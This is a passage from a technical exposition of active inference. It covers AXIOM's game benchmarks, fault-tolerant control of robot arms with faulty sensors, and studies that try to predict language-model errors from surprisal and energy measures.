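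Suppose an object moves along a line 160 pixels long. An empty component gives every position a density of 1/160, and the best of the known motions predicts the next position with a variance of 2. If α is 0.1, the program treats any error up to 4.9 pixels as noise in the known motion and adds a new motion for anything larger. If α is 1, the limit falls to 3.9 pixels. With an error of 4.5 pixels, the program therefore adds a new motion if α is 1, but makes only a small correction to the known motion if α is 0.1.

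As with the three-ball agent's odds, AXIOM computes this signal and acts on it. The signal's meaning is less certain, because an isolated random jump would also create a component, and the model would then include noise as structure. Heins and colleagues tested a subtler case by changing the objects' colours halfway through a game called Explode. The game worked as before, but the program added new object types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its performance dipped before recovering. Changing the objects' shapes didn't cause this problem, because the identity model still recognised them.

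If the model only grew, it would fill up with components that each record a single event. For example, if a player loses a point when a ball hits the bottom of the screen, the recurrent model may store each miss as a separate component at its own location. Every 500 frames, the program samples these components and tries merging similar ones. It keeps a merger if that lowers the expected free energy of its predictions about rewards and motions, and otherwise undoes it. Merging several misses can produce one component that covers the bottom of the screen, including places where no ball has landed yet. This is Bayesian model reduction again, but applied to a model the program has built itself.

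### How well AXIOM plays

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two reinforcement-learning systems on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they made for the comparison. DreamerV3 learns a neural-network model of its environment, while BBF learns which actions lead to reward without building such a model. Each system had 10,000 steps per game. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs, including results for two altered versions of AXIOM, one that couldn't merge components and one that planned without using information gain.

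| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no merging | AXIOM, no information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
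| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six games, with very large leads in Gold and Hunt. Its lead over DreamerV3 in Impact was smaller than the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues report worse results for AXIOM than for either rival in Cross and Drive, but they also write that it did at least as well as both in every game.

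AXIOM was also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updated its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. The comparison covers only fast learning. Heins and colleagues confirmed that the rivals improved with more training where they had seemed to play no better than chance. The games also suit AXIOM's assumptions, because their objects are single-coloured, move smoothly and occasionally interact.

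Merging helped most where the program had to generalise from one part of the screen to another. Without it, the average reward fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. Merging did harm in Cross because, according to Heins and colleagues, early mergers left less information to gain and so discouraged exploration.

The results for information gain support active inference less well. Without it, the average reward was higher in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity leads the agent to informative places that also carry penalties. Total reward counts from the first step, so every such visit lowers the score, and the agent has only 10,000 steps to make up the loss. The three-ball agent also loses points while it explores, but it can't score reliably until it has found the rule. AXIOM evidently learned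 enough in most of these games without looking for information.

Giving the agent more knowledge helped in a similar way. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects must be before they affect each other. When the engineers set that distance by hand for each game, the average reward rose in nine games and was almost unchanged in the tenth.

### Reading the components

Because AXIOM's components refer to positions, colours and motions, people can plot them. For the game Impact, Heins and colleagues drew the recurrent model's components on the screen, green where the program predicted a reward and red where it predicted a penalty. A red patch at the bottom shows that it predicted a loss of points when the player missed the ball. They also plotted the path the program predicted for each object over the next 32 steps, which a viewer can compare with the game.

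Such a map normally shows more than a neural network's weights do, and the merging results are evidence that these components affect play. A second test with the changed colours supports this. When Heins and colleagues told the program in advance that colours might change, and had it identify objects by shape alone after the change, its performance recovered.

The map can still show only relationships that the engineers allowed the model to represent. The recurrent model records an object's nearest neighbour, so if a penalty depended on an object further away, the program would have to express it through position, action or something else it records. The red patch would then correctly show where the program expected a penalty but mislead readers about the cause. Heins and colleagues name the hand-built assumptions as their main limitation, and hope that later versions will learn them from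 data.

Plots of the planner's scores accurately record what it was weighing at each stage of training, but they don't establish that early exploration produced later rewards. In Explode, information gain per step fell during training while expected reward rose, yet AXIOM scored slightly higher in that game without the information-gain term.

### The benchmark and the company

Friston and colleagues wrote that the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark largely inspired the three-ball paper. In this benchmark, agents play unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

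Large language models have since closed that gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent in September when it could carry its internal reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *Results* for November lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Scores are lower in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in that set-up.

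These results bear on Friston and colleagues' claim in the three-ball paper that a system can learn to infer but "cannot learn to be curious", because the value of information depends on what the agent already believes. Their argument rules out a fixed table that matches each observation to an action, but not a trained system that remembers what it has seen. ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, among other abilities, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels in its best set-up and at its highest reasoning setting.

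GPT-6 Astra also builds something like an explicit model of each game. ARC Prize found that its notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote programs to simulate one maze game, including one that compared its predictions with what it then observed. So a language model can produce a prediction error that people can read, even if nobody designed it as an active inference agent. Its notes are not a complete record of its reasoning. It scored at most 62.7 percent when it had to rely on them, and the testers could not see the internal reasoning that raised its score when it did not.

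VERSES AI (2026), the company behind AXIOM and the three-ball agent, had left the field by then. It announced on 18 June that it would end its AI research and development, and that Friston had resigned as chief science officer. It cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product development and the time it would need to earn revenue. It had spent four months looking for investors, a merger or a buyer for its assets without completing a deal. The company's exit is weak evidence about whether the methods work. Heins and colleagues had already published the code for AXIOM and its ten games, so other researchers can test them without the company.

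## A robot arm with a faulty sensor

The three-ball agent and AXIOM received reliable observations, but a physical robot's sensors can fail. An encoder, which measures the angle of a joint, may freeze at its last reading, and a knock can push a camera out of line. Engineers usually look for such faults by predicting each reading and raising an alarm if the actual reading differs too much. An active inference controller already computes these differences, as sensory prediction errors. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference*, used them to detect broken sensors in a simulated robot arm. They first had to change the controller, because in the standard design a large error often isn't caused by a sensor fault.

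### A goal written into the prior

In the standard controller, the goal is part of the prior. Before it takes any reading into account, the model predicts that the arm will move towards its target. The belief about where the arm is now therefore becomes a compromise between the reading and the goal. For one sensor and an arm at rest, a formula from Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, reduces to

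μ = (v_p y + v_y g) / (v_p + v_y)

where μ is the belief, y the reading, g the goal, v_y the sensor's variance and v_p the prior's. This is the precision weighting of the distance sensor, with the goal in place of the expected distance.

Suppose a perfect sensor reads 0, the goal is 1, and the two variances are equal. The belief is then 0.5, which is false, and the resulting error of 0.5 makes the sensor look faulty. The controller depends on this false belief, because the error drives the motors. The torque keeps rising as long as the reading is below the belief. When the arm reaches 0.5, the belief is 0.75 and the error is 0.25. At 1, the reading, belief and goal are equal and the error is zero. The arm has made its prediction come true, much like the simulated agent that followed the Lorenz attractor.

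Engineers can adjust the compromise with a time constant, which sets how quickly the model expects the arm to approach the goal, but no setting gives both an accurate belief and a strong push towards the goal. The example above uses a time constant of 1. With 10, the belief would be 0.01, which is nearly accurate but leaves almost no error to move the arm. With 0.1, the belief would be 0.99. At that extreme, according to Baioumy and colleagues, the controller is equivalent to a PID controller, the ordinary industrial kind that reacts to the distance from the goal.

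### One error with three causes

Three quite different situations can produce exactly the same numbers.

| Situation | True position | Reading | Belief | Sensory error | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm has just received a new goal | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | The arm moves and the error shrinks |
| An obstacle blocks the arm | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | The error stays and the torque grows |
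| The encoder has frozen | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | The error stays, the torque grows and the arm keeps moving |

An observer who waited a moment could rule out the new goal. But if the arm had only this sensor, the observer couldn't tell from the controller whether an obstacle was blocking the arm or the encoder had frozen.

Baioumy and colleagues plotted the sensory error of a healthy arm moving between three targets, and the error rose sharply whenever the target changed. The 2022 paper adds a simulated collision, in which an obstacle held the arm for three seconds. At one point the first joint's sensor read −0.355 radians, while the joint's goal was −0.2. The belief about the joint's position settled at −0.304, so a working sensor appeared to be off by 0.051 radians, about 3 degrees.

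Pezzato, Baioumy and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried to allow for the goal's influence without removing it. In *Active Inference for Fault Tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults*, they added a filter that estimated the arm's position without reference to the goal. From this estimate they calculated how much of the error the goal could explain, and raised an alarm only if the actual error exceeded that amount by more than five standard deviations of sensor noise. Their scheme tolerated larger errors when the belief was further from the filter's estimate. In the 2021 paper they called this threshold too conservative, but warned that a tighter one would cause many false alarms. In the doctoral thesis *Decision-Making in Robotics as Probabilistic Inference*, Baioumy later judged the scheme unworkable in practice because it was prone to false alarms whenever the robot moved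 to a new goal.

The goal also distorts any estimate of how noisy a sensor is. A controller that learns variances from its squared errors, as Bogacz's animal does, would give the perfect sensor in the example a variance of 0.25. The resulting precision partly reflects how hard the controller is pushing towards the goal, so it no longer measures the sensor's quality.

### Taking the goal out of the belief

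Baioumy and colleagues repaired the controller by making the action, u, a separate unknown in the generative model:

p(x, u, y) = p(u|x) p(y|x) p(x)

Here x stands for the positions and speeds of the joints. The goal now appears only in p(u|x), which gives high probability to commands that would bring the arm from its current state to the target. The prior over states, p(x), is an ordinary prediction that each joint will keep its current speed, so its next position will be its last estimated position plus the distance it would cover in one time step.

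If the arm is at rest at 0 and the goal is 1, the prediction, the reading and the belief are all 0, so there is no longer a sensory error. The arm still moves because p(u|x) contains a control rule, such as "command = 2 × (goal − belief)", which gives a command of 2. The difference between the current command and the one the rule gives is also a prediction error, and it jumps when the goal changes. Total free energy therefore still rises with every new goal, although the sensory errors don't. An engineer who monitored the total would get the same false alarms as before.

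A blocked arm also leaves the sensory error close to zero, since the reading and the belief both indicate that the arm isn't moving. A brief error may occur on impact, because the model predicted that the joint would keep its speed. For a joint turning at 1 radian per second and a time step of a millisecond, that error would be 0.001 radians, about the same as the encoder's noise in the simulations.

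A frozen encoder would cause no lasting error either if it were the robot's only sensor, because nothing would contradict it. The simulated arm could detect the fault because it also had velocity sensors and a camera that located the tip of the arm.

### Setting the alarm

Healthy sensors produce some error as well, so the controller needs a threshold. Baioumy and colleagues derived theirs from Chebyshev's inequality, which applies to any distribution with a finite variance:

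P( |ε − m| ≥ kσ ) ≤ 1/k²

Here ε is the error, and m and σ are its average and standard deviation on a healthy robot. If the engineer accepts false alarms in at most 1 percent of checks, k is 10, and the alarm goes off when the error is at least ten standard deviations from its average.

If the errors followed a bell curve, a threshold of 2.6 standard deviations would be enough for the same 1 percent. Chebyshev's inequality makes the alarm less sensitive, but it applies whatever the shape of the distribution, which helps when a distorted camera image feeds into the errors. If a healthy encoder's error has a standard deviation of 0.001 radians, the alarm ignores any error below 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. That is still much better than the standard controller, where a new goal 1 radian away could produce an error of 0.5 radians, or 500 standard deviations.

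Several errors can share one threshold. If the combined distance of n errors from the average is measured in units of their normal spread, the chance that its square reaches n/α is at most α. With two joints and α = 0.01, the threshold is a distance of about 14 units. Baioumy and colleagues include a square root in their definition of the distance, which makes their threshold looser than the inequality requires.

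The guarantee applies to each check separately, so a robot that checks its sensors 100 times a second could stay within the 1 percent limit and still give a false alarm every second on average. In practice the rate would probably be far lower, since errors that follow a bell curve almost never reach ten standard deviations. The guarantee also holds only if the robot at work behaves like the healthy robot used to measure the average and the spread. A new tool that partly hid the arm from the camera could raise the error even if the sensor worked properly.

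### Locating the fault

An alarm doesn't show which sensor is broken, because the controller combines all the sensor readings into one belief. Suppose a joint is at position 1, its encoder has frozen at 0, and the camera correctly places it at 1. If the controller weights both readings equally and gives its own prediction no weight, its belief is 0.5 and each sensor appears to be wrong by 0.5.

Trusting the sensors unequally can make this worse. The simulated encoders had noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and the camera 0.01, which would justify giving an encoder 100 times the camera's precision if both measured the joint on the same scale. The belief would then be 0.01, so the broken encoder would seem to be wrong by 0.01 and the working camera by 0.99. Anyone who blamed the sensor with the larger error would switch off the camera.

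Baioumy and colleagues therefore added two more free energies, one for the encoders and velocity sensors and one for the camera. Each has its own estimate of the arm's position, based only on that group of sensors. A frozen encoder can't affect the camera's estimate, so the error stays within the encoder's group and shows where the fault is.

Once the controller has located the fault, it sets the faulty sensor's precision to zero. In the example, the belief moves from 0.5 to 1 and the motors respond to the arm's true position. The encoder still reads 0, so its raw error is larger than before, but that error has no weight. The errors are therefore part of how this agent decides, both before the alarm, when they shape the belief, and after it, when the controller discards one of them. The engineers had to add the alarm threshold themselves, because minimising free energy would not have produced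 it.

### The frozen encoder and the shifted camera

The simulated arm had two joints and moved through a series of targets. The controller predicted camera readings from joint angles, using a statistical model trained on example positions. After 8 seconds, the researchers froze the first joint's encoder. Recovery began 60 milliseconds later, and the joint finished 0.0027 radians from its target, or about 0.15 degrees. Without recovery, it finished 0.167 radians away, or nearly 10 degrees.

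The arm without recovery also minimised free energy. *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) explains that it stopped where the combined evidence from the frozen encoder and the healthy camera led it. This was the wrong place because the arm's model still treated the encoder as reliable.

In a second test, the researchers shifted the camera's readings by 0.04, four times the standard deviation of the camera's noise. This fault is harder to notice than a frozen encoder on a moving arm, whose error can keep growing. If a single error had the same spread as the camera noise, Chebyshev's inequality would limit false alarms to at most 6 percent of checks at a threshold of four standard deviations. Lanillos, Meo and colleagues (2021) report in their survey of the field, *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial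 Agents*, that fault-tolerant active inference controllers recovered from both kinds of fault in simulation and reached the goal.

The method depends on the robot having a second source of information. After the encoder fault, the controller estimated the first joint's position largely from a noisier camera with a distorted lens. If the camera had also failed, the controller would have had little reliable information left.

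### Losing trust gradually

A threshold treats an error just below it as harmless and one just above it as a complete failure. In the study of precision learning, the controller instead lowers a sensor's precision gradually as its errors grow. The study used the same encoder fault at 8 seconds. The table shows the mean squared difference between the belief and the true position, in units of 0.00001.

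| Method | Joint with the frozen encoder | Healthy joint |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 360 | 200 |
| Gradual loss of precision | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Precision set to zero after an alarm | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The top row is direct evidence that a fault spreads, because the belief about the healthy joint was badly wrong too. Gradual adjustment removed most of the error the fault caused, but its squared error was still about ten times that of the switch. Unlike the switch, it needed neither a threshold nor data from a healthy robot. But it gave no alarm, so a technician wouldn't know that a sensor needed replacing.

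*Beta Residuals* (Baioumy, Hartemink and colleagues, 2022) derives an alarm from the learned precision. The controller stores a sensor's precision as a probability distribution rather than a single value. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and the expected precision is α/β. Each reading adds ½ to α and half the squared error to β. For example, if both start at 5, the expected precision is 1. An error of 1 raises both to 5.5 and leaves the expected precision unchanged, while an error of 4 raises α to 5.5 and β to 13, lowering the expected precision to 0.42. The effect of a large error on β remains after the reading that caused it.

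They tested β as a fault signal in a simulated cruise-control system with two speed sensors and 1,000 faults. A detector based on β ranked a random faulty moment above a random healthy one 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for a detector based on the current prediction error. The improvement is modest, and Baioumy's thesis classifies the method as probabilistic inference outside the active inference framework.

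### What the repair costs

The standard controller elegantly uses a single belief to describe both where the arm is and where it is going. It acts to make that belief true, so it needs no separate rule for choosing commands. The repaired controller gives this up. Like conventional robots, it first estimates the arm's position and then passes the estimate to a control rule. The estimate is a weighted average of a prediction and a sensor reading, as in a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving object. The command settles at the output of the control rule, which can be an ordinary PID controller.

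The 2022 paper maintains that the repaired version is still active inference, and that the bias came from one way of building the controller. This is fair in that the program still minimises a free energy. But free energy now explains less of what the arm does. To explain a particular command, one has to look at the control rule, which another program could use without any free energy.

Baioumy and colleagues measured the practical cost in 100 simulated reaching tasks, with and without random collisions. The averages are below.

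| Measure | Standard | Repaired | Standard, with collision | Repaired, with collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between belief and position (radians) | 0.042 | 0.0004 | 0.170 | 0.0005 |
| Final distance from the goal (radians) | 0.00003 | 0.0058 | 0.00006 | 0.0053 |
| Time to settle (seconds) | 3.70 | 5.15 | 5.04 | 5.86 |
| Overshoot | 0.1% | 8.4% | 43.9% | 11.7% |

The repaired controller's belief was far more accurate than the standard controller's, but the repaired controller brought the arm to rest less precisely and more slowly, and it overshot more when there was no collision. The standard controller loses its advantage when something blocks the arm, because its torque keeps growing until the obstacle moves away, and the arm then swings past its goal. Tuning might narrow some of these differences.

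The same thing happened on a real Franka Panda arm with seven joints. A person pushed, pulled and held the arm while it tried to keep its position. When the person let go, the standard controller overshot by an amount the researchers considered potentially dangerous and liable to damage fruit and vegetables in the supermarket setting they had in mind. The repaired controller behaved well. These tests covered control and contact with people, but the group tested faulty sensors only in simulation, as Baioumy notes in the thesis.

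In the thesis, Baioumy credits the fault-detection work with reducing computation, because the robot uses the same errors to estimate its position and to check its sensors. But Baioumy also wonders whether most of the benefits came from treating several problems in one framework, and whether a framework other than probabilistic inference would have worked as well. Baioumy advises future researchers to pay less attention to work from the active inference community and more to practical robotics methods.

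### Robots since then

Later work applied active inference to longer tasks. In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (2025), Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues at VERSES combined two levels of active inference in a robot that moves around and rearranges objects. The upper level chooses among skills, and the lower level controls the whole body. The robot could recover from failed attempts and needed no training in advance. It outperformed existing methods on three long tasks from the Habitat benchmark, which simulates household robots.

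*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes an experiment with a physical robot arm that learned its model from camera images. A person first demonstrated the movements by remote control. The arm then worked with a dish, a pot, a pan and a lid, along with a blue ball, a red ball or both. It couldn't know in advance which balls were present or where they were, so the experiment tested exploration as well as reaching a goal.

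In March 2026, De Vries wrote that a team of human toddlers would probably beat the winners of the 2025 humanoid robot football championship, whose final featured fully autonomous robots. He cited this gap as a reason to try active inference, but offered no benchmark comparison to show that it would do better.

Robots also failed often in more recent tests on a different task. *ActiveArena* (2026) tested four control programs, none based on active inference, on eight tasks with 20 attempts each. In each task, a robot had to find an object inside a container or behind something else and put it in a basket. Average success ranged from 23.8 to 55.6 percent. Programs with a memory of earlier observations did better, but even the best one found an extra-large T-shirt and put it in the basket in only 40 percent of attempts.

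De Vries argues that a robot that represents its uncertainty as a single "surprise" score can detect that it is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about. The frozen encoder supports this, since neither the total free energy nor the errors around one shared belief were enough to locate the fault. He also expects active inference robots to tolerate faults well if they divide their calculations among many local units, because a missing sensor would then affect only its own part of the model. That may hold for a sensor that stops sending readings, but a frozen encoder keeps sending them, and the other units will treat them as good evidence unless the robot lowers their precision.

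## Predicting wrong answers from a language model's surprise

The robot's engineers could locate a broken sensor because the camera gave them a second source of information. People who use a language model often have no second source to check its answer against, because they don't know the correct answer themselves. Several research groups have therefore looked for signs of error in the numbers a model produces while it reads a question or writes an answer. Their papers use terms such as "surprisal", "energy" and "free energy", but none of the language models they tested is an active inference agent.

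### Three signals from one set of scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it calculates a raw score, f, for every token in its vocabulary. It divides the scores by a temperature, T, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax rule, which the maze agent used to choose between policies. A higher T spreads the probabilities more evenly. Token surprisal is the surprisal of the token that actually comes next. Output entropy is the average surprisal of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so an observer can calculate it before seeing the next token.

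A third signal uses the raw scores directly:

free energy of the scores = −T ln Σ exp(f_i/T)

Since Liu and colleagues (2020), researchers have used this quantity to flag unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs tend to produce some high scores, which make the quantity low.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and T is 1. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is 0.83 nats and the free energy of the scores is −2.41. Adding 10 to every score lowers the free energy to −12.41 but leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged. The free energy can therefore change a lot without affecting the model's answer.

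The formula can give the same number as variational free energy, but only if the scores are logarithms of joint probabilities. In the medical test, the joint probabilities of a positive result with illness and with health were 0.0095 and 0.1485. Using their logarithms as the scores gives 1.845, which is the surprisal of a positive result and the lowest variational free energy that any belief could reach.

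The free energy of a language model's scores is not an upper bound on the surprisal of anything the model has read. The scores don't have to be logarithms of joint probabilities, because the standard training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every score. The free energy also sums over possible next tokens, not over hidden states that could explain the text so far. Its formula contains no separate belief that could be a better or worse approximation to a posterior.

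### Surprise at the question

In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tried to predict a model's mistakes before the model wrote anything. They used five datasets of sentences that may contain figurative language, such as idioms, metaphors, or "Washington" used to mean the US government. Seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters had to decide whether an expression was figurative.

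For each sentence, Mi and colleagues calculated the surprisal and entropy at every token, along with two related measures. One of these, the contextual influence score, measures how much a token helps the model predict the next one. The researchers then trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether the model's answer would be wrong. Some classifiers also received features of the figurative expression and the words around it, which the collections mark.

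They scored the classifiers with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of errors the classifier caught and the share of its error predictions that were correct. The table shows F1, as a percentage, for a small neural network classifier on the idiom collection.

| Model | Average log probability only | Whole-sentence features | With the idiom located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 85.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
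| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0 | 27.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |

The new features helped with the larger models, where average log probability caught no errors, but the results were still weak. On four of the five collections, no classifier scored above 50 for any model with at least 7 billion parameters. Mi and colleagues write that the gains were especially large for small models, but for the smallest Llama the new features did not beat average log probability on any collection.

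A high F1 score can also be misleading, because a classifier that flags every answer as wrong scores 2w/(1 + w), where w is the share of answers that are wrong. On the collection with examples like "Washington", three simple baselines and the whole-sentence features all scored 97.2 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. If that model was wrong about 95 percent of the time, flagging every answer would give the same score.

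Surprisal wasn't the most useful feature for the largest model either. On a dataset of common nouns, such as "glass" used to mean wine, removing surprisal lowered the neural network's F1 by 10.2 points, while removing the contextual influence score lowered it by 28.2. The classifiers show that the model is more likely to misread some sentences than others, but not whether it misread a particular one.

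### An incoherent word that causes less surprise

Surprisal can also fall when a text stops making sense. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models short Dutch stories that psychologists had written for experiments on human readers. In one, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" makes sense only if she ate an apple before.

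| What Megan ate | What she did not eat | "Again ate an apple" | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yellow apple | A green apple | Coherent | Lowest |
| A yellow apple | A green pear | Coherent | Second lowest |
| A yellow pear | A green apple | Incoherent | Second highest |
| A yellow pear | A green pear | Incoherent | Highest |

The models' surprisal was higher on average for the incoherent stories. But mentioning an apple that Megan did *not* eat lowered the surprisal of the incoherent word. In similar stories with "too" instead of "again", the models trained only on Dutch gave about the same average surprisal to a coherent version and an incoherent one, so an alarm based on average surprisal couldn't tell those two versions apart.

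Takmaz and colleagues also compared two of the models with eye-tracking data and found that higher surprisal predicted longer looks at the critical words. This supports using surprisal to measure reading difficulty, but not coherence, because the same distracting apple misleads people too.

They then examined attention, the mechanism a model uses to combine information from earlier tokens. Each attention head assigns weights to those tokens, and attention entropy measures how widely the weights are spread. A wide spread may mean that several words are competing, or that information from all of them is relevant.

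Takmaz and colleagues found the 25 heads whose attention entropy differed most between the two incoherent versions, and blocked the information those heads passed on. The average surprisal of "apple" stayed the same when no apple had appeared earlier, but changed in the other three versions. These heads therefore affect how earlier mentions of an apple influence the prediction. The test doesn't show that their entropy itself matters, because the researchers changed what the heads passed on, not the attention weights.

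The paper's "energy" is a further quantity, borrowed from models of associative memory:

E = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(β x_i·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + (1/β) ln N + ½ M²

Here ξ is the query, the vector an attention head uses to search the earlier text, and the x_i are the keys, the N vectors the head compares with ξ. M is the length of the longest key, and β is a scaling constant. The formula contains the same kind of logarithm as the free energy of the scores, but it sums over earlier tokens instead of possible next tokens.

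Takmaz and colleagues expected energy to be low when one earlier word matched well and high when attention was diffuse. In the Dutch GPT-2 model they plotted, the fully coherent story, in which both pieces of fruit were apples, had the highest energy. They suggest that this happened because several keys matched. But in the formula, extra matches lower the energy if nothing else changes, so other terms must have contributed. Energy distinguishes the versions of the story, but an observer couldn't treat high energy as a sign of incoherence.

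### Reasoning energy

In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve problems in numbered steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. They use "energy" for a measure of how much each step's internal representation changed from one layer of the network to the next, which involves no probabilities.

For each step and layer, the calculation begins with a table of how similar every token's internal vector is to every other's. After centring the table, which removes the tokens' shared average, they compare it with the table for the next layer. The comparison, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), gives 1 when the two tables have the same pattern. The step's energy adds up the differences over all L layers:

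E_t = Σ (1 − CKA(layer l, layer l+1)), for l = 1 to L − 1

Wei and colleagues interpret high energy as effort, because it means the relations between tokens keep changing as the step passes through the network. The number of tokens limits what the measure can detect. With only two, the centred table has the same pattern in every layer, so the energy is always zero however much the vectors change.

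The study tested Llama 3.2 (3B), Gemma 3 (4B) and Phi-4-mini on six datasets. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, CSQA and StrategyQA test common sense, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several facts. Each model answered 800 questions from each dataset except StrategyQA, which had 687.

Wrong answers tended to have lower energy than correct ones at particular points, such as the last step of Phi-4-mini's GSM8K solutions. But final steps usually had the lowest energy in that model and often the highest in the other two. The researchers note that low energy correlates with wrong answers, but that they can't tell whether it contributes to them.

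A trained classifier predicted wrong answers from seven statistics about energy, five about the sequence of step types, and the total number of tokens. Each cell in the table gives three F1 scores in this order: the classifier's, the score from using token count alone, and the score from flagging every answer as wrong, which can be calculated from the share of wrong answers.

| Dataset | Llama | Gemma | Phi |
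|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.532 / 0.514 / 0.516 | 0.293 / 0.200 / 0.277 | 0.621 / 0.617 / 0.620 |
| MATH | 0.801 / 0.789 / 0.794 | 0.746 / 0.691 / 0.675 | 0.769 / 0.769 / 0.765 |
| CSQA | 0.454 / 0.448 / 0.457 | 0.473 / 0.471 / 0.466 | 0.462 / 0.464 / 0.460 |
| StrategyQA | 0.491 / 0.580 / 0.581 | 0.459 / 0.460 / 0.465 | 0.526 / 0.514 / 0.523 |
| HotpotQA | 0.900 / 0.900 / 0.907 | 0.893 / 0.885 / 0.907 | 0.908 / 0.907 / 0.911 |
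| MuSiQue | 0.958 / 0.947 / 0.957 | 0.964 / 0.964 / 0.961 | 0.974 / 0.968 / 0.974 |

On StrategyQA, counting tokens clearly beat the method for Llama and matched it for Gemma, even though the method's classifier also received the token count. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that length provides much of the available signal on short true-or-false questions. Token count also tied with or narrowly beat the method in four of the other comparisons.

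Even so, these F1 scores are weak evidence for either method. In 16 of the 18 cases, the energy classifier's score is within 0.02 of the score from flagging every answer as wrong. Token count's higher score on StrategyQA with Llama could also come from flagging nearly every answer.

A better test is whether a method ranks wrong answers above right ones. Wei and colleagues measure this with the area under the precision-recall curve. On this measure, a random ranking scores about the same as the proportion of answers that are wrong. For Phi on GSM8K, the energy method scored 0.644, token count 0.395 and a random ranking 0.449. For Gemma on MATH, the energy method scored 0.838, token count 0.779 and a random ranking 0.509, so token count alone gave most of the improvement over random. For Llama on StrategyQA, the energy method scored 0.382, lower than a random ranking at 0.409.

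The comparison with ordinary confidence measures is less trustworthy. Outside StrategyQA, ranking answers by average log probability did worse than random in 12 of 15 cases, as would happen if the program had ranked the most confident answers as the most likely to be wrong. On StrategyQA, all four confidence measures scored exactly zero, which is impossible if the test includes any wrong answers. Energy's apparent advantage over these measures may therefore come partly from how the researchers scored them.

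### What length hides

Length affects most signals of this kind. If every token has a surprisal of 0.5 nats, a 10-token answer totals 5 nats and a 100-token answer totals 50. Averaging removes this effect but can hide a bad step. For example, 99 tokens at 0.1 nats and one at 8 average 0.179, about the same as 100 tokens at 0.18.

A model tends to write more when a question is hard, so length can predict mistakes without causing them. An experimenter can test whether length itself affects accuracy by assigning lengths at random. Bogdan (2026) did this in *Free Energy Heuristics*, which applies active inference to chain-of-thought length.

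Bogdan's theory concerns an agent that doesn't know how precise its evidence is. Each new piece of evidence, or cue, gives the agent information about the question but also changes its belief about its own reliability. Bogdan counts that second change as a penalty in expected free energy, and concludes that an agent that is uncertain enough about its precision should stop after a few cues. This conclusion depends on treating the change as a penalty. In the three-ball agent's objective, information about the model's parameters was a benefit, which would favour gathering more evidence.

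Bogdan's simplest example doesn't support early stopping either. An agent faces a yes-or-no question and considers every prior probability of "yes" equally likely. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time provides 0.368 nats of information about the answer and 0.115 about the prior. Stopping early is best only when a cue provides more information about the prior than about the answer. That can't happen here, because the cue is informative about the prior only through the answer. Bogdan reports that stopping after one cue was best in 40 of 1,875 numerical settings, which conflicts with the paper's formula. The main theorem uses a different model, in which the unknown precision also determines how noisy the cues are, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

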